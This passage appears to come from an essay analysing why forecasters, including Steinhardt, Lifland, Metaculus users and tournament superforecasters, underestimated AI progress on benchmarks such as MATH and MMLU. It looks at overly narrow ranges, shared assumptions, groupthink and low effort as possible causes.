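Lifland's record on Metaculus suggests that he drew his probability curves too narrowly on many subjects, not just AI. Far too many results landed among the values he had considered least likely. He didn't have this problem with yes-or-no questions, where nearly all of his predictions below 5% or above 95% turned out right. To correct his curves, he suggested adding a very wide one with a small weight, which would allow for things he hadn't thought of.

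Hypermind's tool prevented forecasters from doing this. Steinhardt, who published his forecasts elsewhere, estimated one tail of his MATH forecast by considering how there might be no progress on the benchmark. He counted six language-model papers that had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, there is an 18% chance of a year without one. He put the chance of a year without a major paper on mathematics at 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but he settled on 12%, partly because a quiet year for language models would probably be a quiet one for mathematics too.

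Overly narrow forecast ranges can't explain why the errors went in the same direction, because outcomes would fall both above and below them unless the medians were also too low. All three communities may have been overconfident, but that only made their underestimates look more extreme.

### A good forecast with partly wrong reasons

Steinhardt listed the likely sources of progress on MATH in a 2022 post and returned to the list in a 2023 post, which allows an unusually direct check of his reasoning.

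| Possible source of improvement | Estimate in July 2022 (points) | Estimated effect by June 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to choose among many answers | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step solutions | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better-trained general model | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

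The effects add up to 18 points, close to the actual gain of 19.3. But the top two sources on Steinhardt's list, which he expected to add about 13 points, together lowered the score by a point. OpenAI's researchers had found a better way of choosing among answers, but the contest's rules excluded it. The model also had much less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, and Steinhardt hadn't considered that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respect.

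The largest gain probably came from a step that OpenAI's researchers took for convenience. To teach the model to put each step of a solution on its own line, they had it write many solutions, then trained it on those with the right final answer. Steinhardt guesses that this added 8 points, because a similar method had raised a model's score on GSM8K, an easier mathematics test, from 74% to 82%. He had expected better step-by-step solutions to help, but mostly through methods used when the model answers a question rather than through extra training.

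He judged his reasoning "good but not great", which is fair. The forecast was good partly because he had listed enough possible improvements for some to make up for others, which is a strength but not the same as knowing what would happen. On MMLU, by contrast, he correctly expected general scaling to matter most, but his median was 4.4 points too low.

The AI Digest respondents who overestimated SWE-bench Verified argued that its tasks suited reasoning models, that companies were working hard to improve their scores, and that benchmark scores rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 80.9%. The many models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

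Steinhardt's review also shows that hindsight can be unreliable, even when the original text is public. In 2023 he recalled having said that a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and asked whether he had underestimated the amount of innovation. In the 2022 post, 14 points was his 25th percentile for the gain if a large organisation tried to improve the score. His median was 21, so progress was slightly slower than his median estimate.

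### One warning, several groups

After June 2022, several groups learned that the Hypermind crowd had failed. Metaculus forecasters could read in the new questions on MATH and MMLU that the 2022 results had landed well outside the crowd's intervals. Steinhardt wrote himself a reminder that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps aim higher. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament also took the crowd's failure as a warning. If all three raised their forecasts, the changes would not be independent, because they would reflect the same evidence.

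The warning seems to have had a lasting effect on Metaculus. In July 2022, its users expected the top scores by June 2025 to be 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. The records by then were at least 94.8% on MATH, if scores on its shorter version count, and at least 92.3% on MMLU. The Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH in June 2025 was at least 43 points too low.

Forecasters who all lacked the same fact should stop underestimating progress once they learn it, while those who shared a false assumption should continue to. Steinhardt and the Metaculus users fit the first description on MATH, since their forecasts for 2023 were slightly too high. The tournament's superforecasters are closer to the second. They had raised their forecasts substantially by the final stage, but still gave the eventual 2024 result less than a 10% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The test is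 imperfect because nobody knows how many of them had read about Minerva or thought hard about it.

Forecasters can also pass on an assumption without noticing. Lifland roughly based his estimate of when AI would transform the world on a report by Cotra, then moved it later because he thought AI might run short of training data and environments. A commentary published with AI Futures Project's review argues that Cotra put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%. Her figure came mainly from one paper about AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Matching AlexNet had become easy, with little left to improve, while researchers working on the strongest models still had many improvements to find. If this is right, a measurement from image recognition influenced at least two well-known forecasts about AI in general. Lifland has since changed his mind on several points. After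 Minerva, he moved his median date for AI winning Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

Discussion can also spread an error. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' first forecasts of the cost of the largest training run in 2030 were much higher than the superforecasters'. After the two groups talked, the experts lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. The final medians were around $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. One reader of Planned Obsolescence saw this as a sign of groupthink among superforecasters, whom the reader had found surprisingly deferential to one another. An impression from a few conversations is weak evidence, but the experts' change of mind means their final forecasts were not independent of the superforecasters'.

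### Effort and incentives

Forecasters may also have been wrong because they didn't try very hard. The Hypermind prizes were small, several tournament participants later said their motivation had faded, and Todd describes his own panel forecasts as rushed. If so, the written reasons might reveal little about what people believed.

More effort didn't reliably produce higher forecasts, however. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety well, but it still expected too little progress on MATH. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 47% of superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts', but the superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

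Carelessness can also lead to errors in both directions. On RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research in AI Digest's survey, people who forecast scores below 0.9 tended to give little reason for them, and some admitted to guessing. Others forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible score implied by the survey's notes, probably because they had not checked the limit.

But low effort would push most forecasts down if the easiest answer is the current score. A record can only stay where it is or rise, so someone who glances at the current score and adds a little will usually be too low when progress is fast. The Hypermind participant suspected this had happened. Low effort and staying close to the current score may therefore be the same mistake. An organiser could test this by hiding the current score from some forecasters and paying others more.
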